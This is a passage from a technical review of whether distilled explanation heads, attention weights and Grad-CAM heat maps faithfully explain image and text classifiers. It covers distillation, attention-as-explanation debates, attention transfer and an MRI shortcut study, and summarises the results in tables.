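The amount of data also matters. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) trained students on different amounts of the teacher's training data. With 10% of CIFAR-100, a student reached 35.4% accuracy from labels and 60.8% from the teacher's probabilities. With all the data, using the teacher's probabilities added only about two points. Students never agreed completely with the teacher, however much data they had, but those whose agreement rose most also gained most in accuracy. Stanton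 and colleagues had found cases where closer copying lowered accuracy. In language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between agreement and accuracy. A student's accuracy is therefore an unreliable guide to how well it has copied its teacher. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues more generally that a retained score shouldn't be enough to show that distillation succeeded.

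Lanzillotta and colleagues also compared the networks' internal features by checking whether student and teacher treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. Distilled image classifiers had features closer to the teacher's than classifiers trained on labels did, although the students received only the teacher's outputs. In language models, the distilled students' features were often further from the teacher's. For images, at least, training a student to copy the teacher's outputs seems to make it reproduce some of the teacher's internal computation.

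### Different cues behind the same answers

Similar features don't show that the student and teacher rely on the same evidence. The clearest tests plant several cues in the data and check which ones each network uses. *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?* (Wu, Lubana and colleagues) takes this approach.

In one of their tasks, the input is a string of ones and zeros. A control bit selects one segment, and the label depends on whether that segment contains an odd or even number of ones. The teacher learned this hard rule. The distillation data also contained a shortcut, a separate short stretch of bits that could give the answer. The more often the shortcut gave the right label, the longer the student took to learn the rule. When the shortcut always worked, the student never learned the rule.

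This is a trained version of the earlier example, in which two patches always carry the same signal. As in that example, more varied data helped, and the student learned the hard rule whenever part of the data lacked the shortcut.

In another task, each image joined a CIFAR-10 photograph to a picture of clothing with the same class number. The position of a box of random pixels could also reveal the class. Some students learned to classify by the clothing even though the teacher's training data lacked that cue. They could do this because the clothing matched the box's position in the distillation data.

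Wu and colleagues tried two remedies. The first also matches the two networks' input gradients, which measure how their probabilities respond to small changes in each pixel or bit. This sped up learning of the hard rule, provided that some examples lacked the shortcut, but had a subtle effect on the picture task. The second matches internal features. It gave the lowest KL divergence between the networks' outputs but reduced accuracy by around 40%. The tasks are artificial and the researchers warn against generalising from them, but the results show that a student can reach the teacher's answers using different evidence.

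### Matching explanations as well as answers

Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Good Teachers Explain*, proposed a more direct remedy, training the student to match the teacher's heat maps too. Their method, called e²KD, uses the loss

$$L = L_{\text{KD}} + \lambda\,\big[1 - \cos\big(E_{\text{teacher}}, E_{\text{student}}\big)\big]$$

where $E$ is a network's heat map for the class that the teacher predicts. The cosine equals 1 when two maps have the same shape and 0 when they highlight entirely different places. The loss compares the two maps picture by picture, so it would detect the swapped maps that IA-ViT's regulariser misses.

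For ordinary convolutional networks, the maps come from Grad-CAM, which weights each feature map of a late layer by how strongly it affects the class score, then adds them up. The student's map is therefore computed from its own prediction, and training can change the map only by changing the features or how the prediction depends on them. An attention map in a separate explanation head has no such link to the classifier head.

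The main test used Waterbirds-100, a set of pictures of land birds and water birds. In the training pictures, land birds always appear on land and water birds on water, so a model can classify the birds from the background alone. The teacher was a ResNet-50 that earlier work had guided to rely on the bird rather than the background. The students, smaller ResNet-18 networks, learned from these training pictures. The researchers then tested them on mismatched pictures, such as a water bird on land.

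The teacher got only 61.2% of the mismatched pictures right, so agreement with the teacher is a fairer measure of copying than accuracy. There are only two classes, so whenever a student and the teacher disagree, exactly one of them is right. The last column uses this fact to give the share of the teacher's correct answers that each student reproduced, calculated from the published figures. All figures are percentages.

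| Student | Agreement, usual background | Accuracy, mismatched | Agreement, mismatched | Teacher's correct answers reproduced, mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain distillation | 95.5 | 31.1 | 61.8 | 44 |
| e²KD | 97.6 | 36.8 | 69.1 | 55 |
| Plain distillation, five times longer | 97.5 | 37.9 | 69.2 | 56 |
| e²KD, five times longer | 98.8 | 47.7 | 80.2 | 73 |

On pictures with the usual background, the plain student looked like an excellent copy of the teacher. On pictures with mismatched backgrounds, it reproduced fewer than half of the teacher's correct answers, and its accuracy was well below the 50% expected from guessing. It had evidently learned to rely heavily on the background. Its heat maps sometimes highlighted the background even when its answer was right.

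Matching the maps helped the student on the mismatched pictures, so it changed what the student relied on as well as how its maps looked. But even after the longer training, the e²KD student missed more than a quarter of the answers that the teacher got right. In Parchami-Araghi and colleagues' comparison, a method that matches the networks' intermediate features did about as well, with 79.5% agreement after the longer training.

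A test on PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs with boxes drawn around the objects, used two teachers with different kinds of maps. One teacher's maps had 75.7% of their weight inside the boxes, and the other's had 65.0%. Their students trained with plain distillation scored 60.1% and 58.9%, so the students' maps barely depended on the teacher. The e²KD students scored 71.1% and 60.3%. A student trained without a teacher scored 50.0%, so plain distillation did help, but most of that improvement seems to be general rather than copied from a particular teacher's focus.

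On ordinary data, the explanation loss made little difference to the student's answers when training used all of ImageNet. A ResNet-18 student agreed with its ResNet-34 teacher 76.8% of the time without distillation, 81.2% with it and 81.6% with e²KD. The gain was larger with 50 pictures per class, where e²KD raised agreement from 55.5% to 61.7%. *Learning to Reason* (2026) applies a similar idea to measurements over time, and also finds that students trained on the teacher's importance scores have maps more similar to the teacher's than students trained without them.

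### Heat maps after distillation

There is evidence that plain distillation passes on some of the teacher's focus. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* reports that students indirectly pick up properties such as how the teacher locates objects. According to Parchami-Araghi and colleagues, that paper found that the students' Grad-CAM maps were closer to the teacher's than an independently trained network's maps were.

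A student's map could resemble the teacher's and still be a poor explanation of the student. Wilfling, Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich (2024), in *Evaluating the Quality of Saliency Maps for Distilled Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested how well the maps explain the student. They distilled a ResNet-50 into a network a tenth of its size on 50 ImageNet classes, varying the balance between learning from the labels and learning from the teacher, and trained five students at each setting. They scored four versions of Grad-CAM for localisation and, by deleting pixels, for faithfulness. They also blacked out random rectangles in the training images, so that images with deleted pixels would be similar to those the students were trained on.

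Students trained only on labels had the best maps of all the students on every measure. Those trained only on the teacher were the most accurate, averaging 84.4% against the teacher's 81.5%, but their maps were worse. Students trained on a mixture of the two losses generally had the worst maps. This is puzzling because the printed loss has no factor of $T^2$. Without it, the teacher would have almost no influence on the mixtures at the temperature of 50 that Wilfling and colleagues used, so these students should have resembled the ones trained on labels.

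Czufarow and Babin (2026), in *Transferring Visual Explanations*, found a different pattern when they distilled a ResNet-152 into a ResNet-34 on ImageNet. The maps were worst at the highest weight on the teacher, 90%, where accuracy fell by 2.3% and all four map scores fell, one of them by 27%. With 10% of the weight on the teacher, accuracy rose by 1%, and coarse maps lay on the object slightly more than without distillation. In more detailed maps, the share of the map's weight on the object fell in all five settings. These are localisation scores, so a fall could mean that the student used the background more or that the maps described the student less well. The two studies are a reason to check a distilled network's maps, but they are too small and inconsistent to predict how distillation will change them.

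### What changes with a shared backbone

None of these experiments attach two heads to one backbone. The training failures that Stanton and colleagues found should be much milder in that setup, because the explanation head uses the classifier's own features and has only a few layers to learn. The nearest comparison is the ResNet-20 student that began close to its teacher's final weights, and it copied its teacher almost perfectly. Even so, the explanation head in FLINT's post-hoc version did not copy its classifier exactly, perhaps because it has to predict from a few dozen attributes.

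Explanation heads need the same control. Training a second explanation head on the true labels, with the same frozen backbone, and measuring how often it agrees with the classifier head would take little compute. Only agreement beyond that level would be evidence of copying. The result with the nearly certain teacher probably also applies to explanation heads, at least when the classifier head is very accurate, like IA-ViT's on Dog and Cat.

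An explanation head is less likely than Wu and colleagues' students to use a different cue from its teacher, but it still can. Those students learned their own features and could pick up any cue in the data, whereas an explanation head depends on what the backbone represents. Training encourages the backbone to represent the cues that the classifier head uses. But a pretrained backbone like IA-ViT's can represent many others, and joint training with the explanation head can add more.

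The findings on map quality are the least applicable to explanation heads, because Wilfling and colleagues used a student's map to explain the student itself, while an explanation head's map has to explain another head.

One could adapt the e²KD loss to two heads by computing a Grad-CAM map at the shared layer from each head's prediction. In the two-patch example, the classifier head's map would lie entirely on the first patch and the explanation head's on the second. The explanation loss would be 1, even though neither the distillation loss nor IA-ViT's regulariser could be reduced further. But if an earlier layer had copied the tag's signal into a patch of grass, both maps would highlight the grass and the explanation loss would be zero.

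## Attention weights as explanations: the experiments on text classifiers

IA-ViT's regulariser makes the explanation head's attention map more like the backbone's, which can help only if the backbone's map is a reasonable explanation. In 2019, researchers argued over whether attention explains predictions. They mostly used text classifiers, which are much simpler than a vision transformer and have only one attention layer, and therefore only one attention map.

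In these classifiers, an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, processes the text word by word in both directions and gives each word $t$ a hidden state $h_t$, a vector that depends on the word and its neighbours. The attention layer then gives each word a weight $\alpha_t$, and the classifier predicts the label from the weighted average of the hidden states, $\sum_t \alpha_t h_t$. People often highlight words in the text according to their weights, as if the words with the largest weights were the reasons for the prediction.

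### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested the use of attention weights as explanations on ten datasets, including film reviews, news articles, hospital discharge summaries and questions about short texts. They reasoned that if the weights explain the prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

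The experiments compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in the word's input, and leave-one-out measures how much the prediction changes when the word is deleted. The table gives the average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between each measure and the attention weights for some of the datasets. In the middle column, a simpler network replaces the LSTM and computes each hidden state from one word alone.

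| Texts | Gradient, LSTM | Gradient, one word per state | Leave-one-out, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews, predicted positive | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Discharge summaries, predicted diabetic | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Newsgroup posts, predicted baseball | 0.07 | 0.79 | 0.06 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Questions that need two supporting facts | −0.02 | 0.68 | −0.01 |

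Jain and Wallace don't treat gradients or leave-one-out as ground truth. *Order in the Court* (2021) found that importance measures often disagree with each other, so a low correlation with one of them proves little. But in Jain and Wallace's LSTMs, gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention. The middle column also suggests a cause, since attention agrees fairly well with the gradient when each state contains only its own word, but much less once the LSTM has mixed in neighbouring words. A vision transformer's patch vectors have the same problem because they mix in information from other patches.

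For the second test, Jain and Wallace kept the trained network fixed and changed only the attention weights. In one negative film review, "waste" was among the most heavily weighted words. Randomly shuffling all the attention weights changed the predicted probability by a median of only 0.006.

They then searched, one text at a time, for the most different weights that would change the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for the question-answering tasks). To measure the difference between maps $\alpha$ and $\beta$, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

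$$\text{JSD}(\alpha,\beta) = \tfrac12\,\text{KL}(\alpha\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12\,\text{KL}(\beta\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \tfrac12(\alpha+\beta)$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 for identical attention maps and 0.69 for maps that have no words in common. Swapping weights of 0.9 and 0.1 between two words gives 0.37. For many texts in every dataset, the search found maps whose divergence from the original was close to the maximum. In the film review, it moved the emphasis from "waste" to "was", and the prediction stayed at 0.01.

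The main exception was diabetes. When the network predicted that a patient was diabetic, changing the attention weights usually did change the prediction, probably because a few words in the summary are decisive.

Serrano and Smith ran a related test in the same year, summarised in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021). They removed words in order of importance and recorded how soon the decision flipped. Ranking words by attention weight combined with its gradient worked better than ranking them by weight alone. AGCAM, usually the strongest of the post-hoc methods compared with IA-ViT, also combines attention weights with their gradients.

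### Weights that a trained network would produce

Jain and Wallace conceded that the network's own attention layer might never produce the attention maps their search found. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, made this their central objection. The attention layer learns its weights together with the rest of the network, and replacing them by hand breaks that connection. The search also has too much freedom, because it starts afresh for every review and can adjust one weight per word, or 179 weights for an average IMDb review, while preserving only one output.

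Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the tasks needed attention by training networks whose attention weights were always equal. They measured performance by F1, which combines the share of positive cases found with the share of positive predictions that are right. Equal weights lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes and from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDb, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one of the two news datasets. They dropped both news datasets, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". This is a fair criticism of the experiment, but it is less reassuring for users, who can't tell from a highlighted text whether the network needed its attention layer.

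They then trained complete alternative networks to give the same predictions as the original with different attention. For an alternative network $a$ and an original $b$, the loss is

$$L = \text{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

With two classes, the total variation distance (TVD) is the difference in predicted probability. The objective is nearly IA-ViT's with one sign changed, since the first term trains the model to copy the predictions and the second pushes the maps apart. The alternatives below are the best-performing ones whose maps differ from the original by at least 0.4 on average.

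| Dataset | Original F1 | Alternative F1 | Difference in predictions (TVD) | Difference in maps (JSD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
| SST (film review sentences) | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |

So ordinary training methods can find networks with nearly the same predictions and very different attention. On most datasets, making the attention maps more different changed the predictions more than expected from Jain and Wallace's search, though on SST it barely changed them. Distillation of an explanation head can therefore succeed almost completely while the two attention maps remain far apart.

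Alternative attention weights may also be easier to find than this experiment suggests. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, point out that training the new network to copy the original's predictions, including its mistakes, pushes it towards similar patterns in the data and therefore similar attention. They also describe work by Pruthi and colleagues, who trained networks to keep their attention off chosen words without losing accuracy. A network could therefore learn to hide its reliance on a biased cue.

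### Useful weights and faithful weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter's most favourable result for attention comes from using its weights in a simpler network. This network processes each word without access to its neighbours, then takes a weighted average of the results, using weights from another source. The table gives the simpler network's F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
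|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Alternative LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original LSTM's weights are better than the ones the simple network learns for itself, so they aren't arbitrary. On both sets of film reviews, the alternative network's weights are worse than equal weights. But the alternative maps in this test are further from the originals (about 0.6) than those in the previous table, so the milder ones might have done better.

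The test also does not measure faithfulness. Weights that emphasise informative words can help another network find the label, but the LSTM may not have relied on those words. The weights could even encode the label themselves, as with the selectors that Jethani and colleagues studied, because the LSTM processes the whole text before assigning them.

Wiegreffe and Pinter argue more broadly that attention provides "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation". Suppose a review calls a film both boring and a waste of time. A map that highlights either word gives a sensible reason for the negative label, and neither map makes the other false. They accept, though, that Jain and Wallace's demand for a unique map makes sense for people who want to know how the model links its input to its output. They say their own results should give pause to anyone looking for one true, faithful account.

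The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. An attention map that is one of several possible explanations may be enough if the goal is to give a plausible reason. Designers of explanation heads promise faithfulness, so they need to show that the classifier used the highlighted evidence, not just that it could have.

### Making hidden states less alike

Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, found that shuffling the weights changes so little because the LSTM's hidden states are too similar. Suppose two words have the hidden states $(1, 0.1)$ and $(1, -0.1)$. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give an average of $(1, 0.08)$, and swapping them gives $(1, -0.08)$, which is almost the same. With hidden states of $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the swap would change the average from $(0.9, 0.1)$ to $(0.1, 0.9)$.

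They measured this similarity by conicity, the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean of all of them:

$$\text{conicity}(H) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\cos(h_t, \bar h)$$

It was between 0.43 and 0.77 for the LSTMs, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for vectors pointing in random directions. Their remedy adds conicity to the training loss:

$$L = -\log p(y \mid x) + \lambda\,\text{conicity}(H)$$

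The results for Yelp reviews are typical of the sentiment datasets:

| Measure | Ordinary LSTM | With the conicity penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 95.6 | 95.4 |
| Conicity | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| Attention on punctuation (%) | 28.6 | 3.1 |
| Attention on words sufficient for the prediction (%) | 43.8 | 57.4 |
| Correlation with gradients (Pearson) | 0.55 | 0.79 |

On Yelp, the ordinary LSTM gave punctuation far more attention than its 11% share of the text. With the penalty, shuffling the weights changed predictions much more, and in several datasets fewer hidden states had to be erased before the prediction changed. But accuracy on the CNN questions fell from 63.1% to 58.2%, and on SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation between attention and gradients fell from 0.58 to 0.51.

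The researchers also tried a stricter version, which subtracts from each hidden state its component along the mean of the earlier hidden states. Accuracy rose from 40.1% to 56.1% on one question-answering task but fell to 54.3% on the CNN questions.

The shuffling result is the weakest evidence for faithfulness here, because making the hidden states different almost guarantees that result. It shows that the weights matter for combining the states, but not which words the states describe. Conicity doesn't show this either because, like the MMD in IA-ViT's regulariser, it would be the same if every hidden state moved to a different word's position. The gradient correlations and the attention on sufficient words are better evidence, since both concern the input words themselves. Annotators also preferred the new maps for 72.3% of Yelp reviews, but this measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

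### Keeping each word in its own hidden state

Tutek and Šnajder addressed the link between states and words directly. They argue that a classification loss gives the network no reason to keep information about a word in that word's hidden state. They therefore tried several ways of keeping it there. The simplest add the word's embedding (its input vector) to the hidden state or attach it to the end. Another penalises the squared distance between the two:

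$$L_{\text{tying}} = \frac{\delta}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|h_t - e_t\|^2$$

Here $e_t$ is the embedding of word $t$, $T$ is the number of words, and $\delta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike conicity, this loss rises if the hidden states swap positions.

The last method gives the LSTM a second task. It hides 15% of the words at random, and the network has to predict each missing word from the hidden state at its position. The prediction layer reuses the word embeddings and stays frozen, so the network has to put the information needed for the prediction into the hidden states.

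To test the effect, Tutek and Šnajder compared each network's performance under its trained attention weights and under shuffled ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept a prediction that stays the same when the weights change, if the network would never produce the changed weights. Tutek and Šnajder prefer predictions that change with the weights, because these leave fewer rival explanations. They conclude that with a word-level objective, attention can credibly give faithful interpretations of recurrent networks, but they tested only single-layer LSTMs on two-class tasks.

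Jain and Wallace's middle column supports the diagnosis, since attention matched the gradient best when each state contained only its own word. But removing all context can greatly reduce accuracy. In experiments by Mohankumar and colleagues, a network without context answered 42% of questions correctly on the simplest question-answering task, against 99.1% for the LSTM. A tying penalty lets the network mix in context only where this lowers the classification loss by more than it raises the penalty.

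IA-ViT has no tying penalty. In the earlier example, where the backbone copies the source tag's signal into a patch of grass, such a penalty would at least discourage the copying.

### Penalties that only align two maps

Rong, Scheerer and Kasneci (2024), in *Faithful Attention Explainer*, built a system, FAE, that explains an image classifier in sentences. A text generator writes the sentence one word at a time, and for each word an attention layer weights the regions of the classifier's feature map. At that point, the layer knows only the earlier words. A second pass therefore computes the attention again using the whole sentence, and the loss penalises the difference:

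$$L_\alpha = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\|\alpha_t - \bar\alpha_t\|_1$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the first map for word $t$ and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the second. This may help the generator connect the word "belly" with the bird's belly. But both maps come from the text generator, so the penalty can be zero whatever the classifier relied on. It is even further from a guarantee of faithfulness than IA-ViT's regulariser, which at least uses a map from the classifier's own backbone.

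Rong and colleagues measure faithfulness by finding the part of the picture nearest the peak of the classifier's Grad-CAM map and checking whether the sentence describes that part in the words people used. On bird photographs, FAE scored 39.4, compared with 37.4 for an earlier caption generator with a similar attention layer but no alignment penalty. Replacing FAE's attention with the Grad-CAM map during sentence generation raised its score to 44.3, but that gain is partly circular because the metric also uses Grad-CAM to choose the part the sentence should describe. Aligning FAE's two maps gained only two points, which is the more telling result.

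Training attention to match a well-chosen external map of word importance can work better. *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (2019) trained attention to match the words people had marked as the reason for a label. On its main corpus, this also brought attention closer to the words the model's hidden states relied on. Before this training, attention sometimes picked the marked word less often than chance. The marked reasons were short and specific, which may explain why plausibility and faithfulness improved together here, though they often don't.

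### Attention in current transformers

Transformers have many attention layers, and recent experiments show that attention can play a clear role in how they work without being a good explanation. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied a language model instructed not to use a particular word. When the model was very likely to use the word anyway, the words "Do not" received 0.6% of its attention whether it avoided the word or used it. The forbidden word in the instruction received 1.2% when the model avoided it and 1.1% when the model used it. These figures are averages over many attention heads, so a few heads could still have behaved differently. But a heat map made by the same averaging, as IA-ViT's reference map is, would look almost identical for opposite outcomes. The paper describes attention as a "routing" signal, which directs information between words without indicating whether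 the model uses it.

*On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that this routing matters. The teacher was a large vision transformer pretrained to fill in missing parts of images. A new student received only the teacher's attention maps, from every layer and head, and had to learn all its features from scratch.

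| Training method | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| From scratch | 83.0 |
| Using the teacher's attention maps directly | 85.1 |
| Learning to match the teacher's attention maps | 85.7 |
| Starting from all the teacher's weights | 85.7 |

Attention maps alone gave as much benefit as copying the whole pretrained network. This result would be hard to get if the maps were as arbitrary as a strong reading of Jain and Wallace might suggest.

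Yet the student's features differed significantly from the teacher's, and averaging the student's predictions with those of the fine-tuned teacher raised accuracy to 86.3%. So two networks can share attention maps and still compute different things from them, like the two heads in the earlier two-patch example. Accuracy also kept rising as Li and colleagues transferred attention maps from more layers, levelling off at about the last 15 of 24. IA-ViT's regulariser, by contrast, copies one averaged map from one layer.

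Copying a teacher's attention map doesn't always help the student network, either. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers*, repeated the experiment with 20 teachers from 11 families of vision transformer. Seven families helped their students, but students of the other four (DINOv2, its variant with registers, CLIP and BEiTv2) did worse than networks trained from scratch. With small networks and a short training run, students reached 63.1% without a teacher, 75.6% when matching the attention of a DeiT teacher, and 61.7% when matching DINOv2's, and training five times as long didn't close the gap.

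The teachers in the failing families have components that the standard student lacks, such as LayerScale, which rescales each layer's output. When Qin and colleagues added these components to the student, with random starting values, teachers from all four families began to help it. The components lowered the student's accuracy when it trained without a teacher, so they don't explain the gain by themselves. How well a teacher's maps located the object did not predict whether transfer would work.

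Qin and colleagues conclude that a student can match the teacher's attention and still be unable to use it. This is a particular concern for IA-ViT because its regulariser matches maps from two different kinds of attention layer.

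## Brain scans: heat maps that move to the right place

An explanation head can mislead because it uses different evidence from the classifier. One way to avoid this is to remove the head, compute the heat map from the classifier's own prediction, and train the classifier with an extra loss to improve its maps. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, tested this approach on brain scans. The maps moved towards the tumours, but three tests of faithfulness gave three different results on whether the maps had become better explanations.

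### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

The maps come from Grad-CAM, which the e²KD experiments also used. A late layer of a convolutional network produces feature maps, small grids that record how strongly a learned pattern appears at each place in the image. Grad-CAM gives each feature map a weight, the average gradient of the class's logit over the cells of the grid:

$$\alpha_k^t = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{p,q}\frac{\partial y^t}{\partial F^k_{p,q}}$$

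Here $y^t$ is the logit for class $t$ and $F^k$ is the $k$-th feature map, with $H$ rows and $W$ columns. The heat map is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero:

$$g^t(x) = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k^t F^k\Big)$$

Suppose a horse photograph has four cells, showing the source tag, the horse's head, grass and sky. One feature map has the values 3, 0, 1 and 0 and a weight of 0.5. Another has the values 0, 2, 0 and 2 and a weight of −0.25. The weighted sum is 1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5. Grad-CAM sets the negative values to zero, which gives a heat map of 1.5, 0, 0.5 and 0, with three quarters of its total on the tag. It then enlarges this grid to the size of the picture.

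Akter and colleagues took the feature maps from the last group of layers in a ResNet-50. A standard ResNet-50 averages each of these maps over the grid and computes the logits as weighted sums of the averages. Before Grad-CAM removes the negative values, the cells of the heat map therefore add up to the logit, apart from a constant. This makes the map an accurate account of the network's last step. But the grid has only 12 by 12 cells for a 384 by 384 pixel image, and earlier layers have mixed information from a large part of the image into each cell, so a cell's position doesn't establish where its evidence came from. The same is true of the patches of a vision transformer.

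### A loss that makes the map follow the image

Pillai, Abbasi Koohpayegani and colleagues introduced the loss in *Consistent Explanations by Contrastive Learning* (2021). They reasoned that flipping or cropping a picture should flip or crop its heat map in the same way.

For each picture $x_i$, the training program computes the Grad-CAM map $g_i(x_i)$ for the class that the network predicts. It applies a random combination of scaling, cropping and flipping, $T_i$, to this map. It then applies the same $T_i$ to the picture itself and computes a new map for the same class. The loss rewards similarity between these two maps, relative to the maps of the other pictures in the batch:

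$$L_i = -\log \frac{\exp\big(\text{sim}(T_i(g_i(x_i)),\, g_i(T_i(x_i)))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp\big(\text{sim}(T_i(g_i(x_i)),\, g_j(T_j(x_j)))/\tau\big)}$$

The similarity is the cosine between two maps, and the temperature $\tau$ is 0.5. If a map in a batch of three pictures has a similarity of 0.9 with its counterpart and 0.3 and 0.2 with the maps of the other two pictures, the loss is 0.44. If the similarity with its counterpart falls to 0.5, the loss rises to 0.80.

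The comparison with other pictures penalises a network that always produces the same blob in the middle of its map. Such a network would pass a simple flip test perfectly, but under this loss the blob is equally similar to all three maps, which gives a value of $\log 3 = 1.10$.

The total loss is the cross-entropy plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the $L_i$. Computing it doesn't require outlines of the objects, and the contrastive part doesn't require labels either. On ImageNet, training with this loss raised the share of a ResNet-50's heat map inside the object's box from 54.8% to 71.8% and the insertion score from 0.486 to 0.522, while accuracy fell from 76.1% to 74.6%.

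Pillai and colleagues state that they assume Grad-CAM is truthful. The loss does not test this assumption or favour the object over a shortcut. For example, when a horse photograph is mirrored, its source tag moves to the opposite corner, and a map that follows the tag satisfies the loss as well as one that follows the horse.

### What changed in the brain scans

The dataset contains 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients, each with a glioma, meningioma or pituitary tumour. Radiologists had outlined every tumour, but Akter and colleagues used the outlines only for evaluation. They divided the patients into five groups and tested on each group in turn, so that no patient's scans were in both the training and test data. The table gives the averages and standard deviations over the five groups.

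| Measure | Better if | Ordinary training | With the contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | Higher | 93.63 ± 1.91 | 94.87 ± 1.56 |
| Map's peak inside the tumour (%) | Higher | 27.24 ± 3.76 | 36.02 ± 4.00 |
| Share of the map inside the tumour (%) | Higher | 11.17 ± 1.60 | 18.01 ± 2.70 |
| Insertion | Higher | 0.73 ± 0.06 | 0.78 ± 0.07 |
| Deletion | Lower | 0.36 ± 0.07 | 0.41 ± 0.07 |
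| Region removal (IROF) | Higher | 0.57 ± 0.04 | 0.57 ± 0.07 |

IROF resembles deletion, but it divides the image into regions (70 here) and removes one region at a time. Its score is high when the confidence falls early.

Both localisation measures improved clearly, with average gains for all three tumour types. Among the faithfulness measures, insertion improved, deletion got worse and IROF stayed the same. There is no consistent sign that faithfulness improved, but the changes in insertion and deletion are smaller than the variation between patient groups, so the results don't show that it fell either. Insertion and IROF also changed in opposite directions within individual tumour types. For gliomas, insertion rose from 0.81 to 0.92 while IROF fell from 0.42 to 0.39. For meningiomas, insertion fell from 0.96 to 0.90 while IROF rose from 0.44 to 0.53.

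The improvement in localisation is also modest in absolute terms. With the contrastive loss, the heat map's peak still lay outside the tumour in almost two thirds of the scans, and 82% of the map was outside it.

Akter and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They used one dataset, one network, one heat-map method and one random seed, so the five groups show how results vary between patients but not between training runs. Some random crops kept as little as 8% of the image and could have removed the tumour altogether. They also did not measure how consistently the maps followed flips and crops, which is the property the loss trains for. A few example images suggest that this consistency improved, but by how much is unknown.

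### A dataset with a known shortcut

A tumour classifier trained on this dataset may not rely on the tumour. Wallis and Buvat (2022), in *Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset*, achieved high accuracy on these images without any information about the tumour itself. They attribute this to how radiologists selected the slices. A full scan consists of many slices, and a radiologist picks ones that show the tumour well. Pituitary tumours, for example, grow at the base of the brain, so the anatomy in the slice can reveal the diagnosis.

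If a classifier recognised the slice rather than the tumour, a faithful map would highlight the surrounding anatomy. Moving that map onto the tumour would make it look more medically plausible but describe the classifier less accurately. The results for pituitary scans are consistent with a classifier of this kind. Both networks classified over 94% of these scans correctly, but the map's peak was inside the tumour in only 7% of cases with ordinary training and 13% with the contrastive loss. Akter and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove the networks used anything other than the tumour, since Grad-CAM itself could have caused the poor localisation.

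These images are still widely used. According to *Does the Quantum Layer Help?*, they are part of a popular collection of 7,200 slices, in which all the tumour-free images come from a different source. That could give a classifier another shortcut.

### Why removal scores are hard to interpret

Insertion and deletion should reveal whether a classifier relies on the tumour or its surroundings, but both scores depend on how the classifier responds to damaged images. The figures for the ordinary network show how much this could matter:

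| Tumour type | Insertion | Deletion | IROF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meningioma | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Glioma | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Pituitary | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0.91 |

Meningiomas have the best insertion score and the worst deletion score, while pituitary tumours have the reverse. A likely reason is that the network tends to predict "meningioma" when most of an image is missing. Its confidence in "meningioma" would then stay high whichever pixels were removed, which raises both scores. Its confidence in "pituitary" would collapse after almost any damage, which lowers both. The scores would then depend more on this default prediction than on the quality of the maps. Removing pixels from the same scans in random order would test this, because a default prediction would produce the same pattern.

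The fill-in value also affects the scores. Much of a brain scan is already black, so replacing those pixels with black changes nothing, and a map that correctly highlighted the empty space around the head would get no credit. Inside the brain, a black patch could look like fluid, which is also dark in this type of scan. Grey or blurred patches would create different artefacts. Akter and colleagues name the software that computed their scores but don't report the fill-in value.

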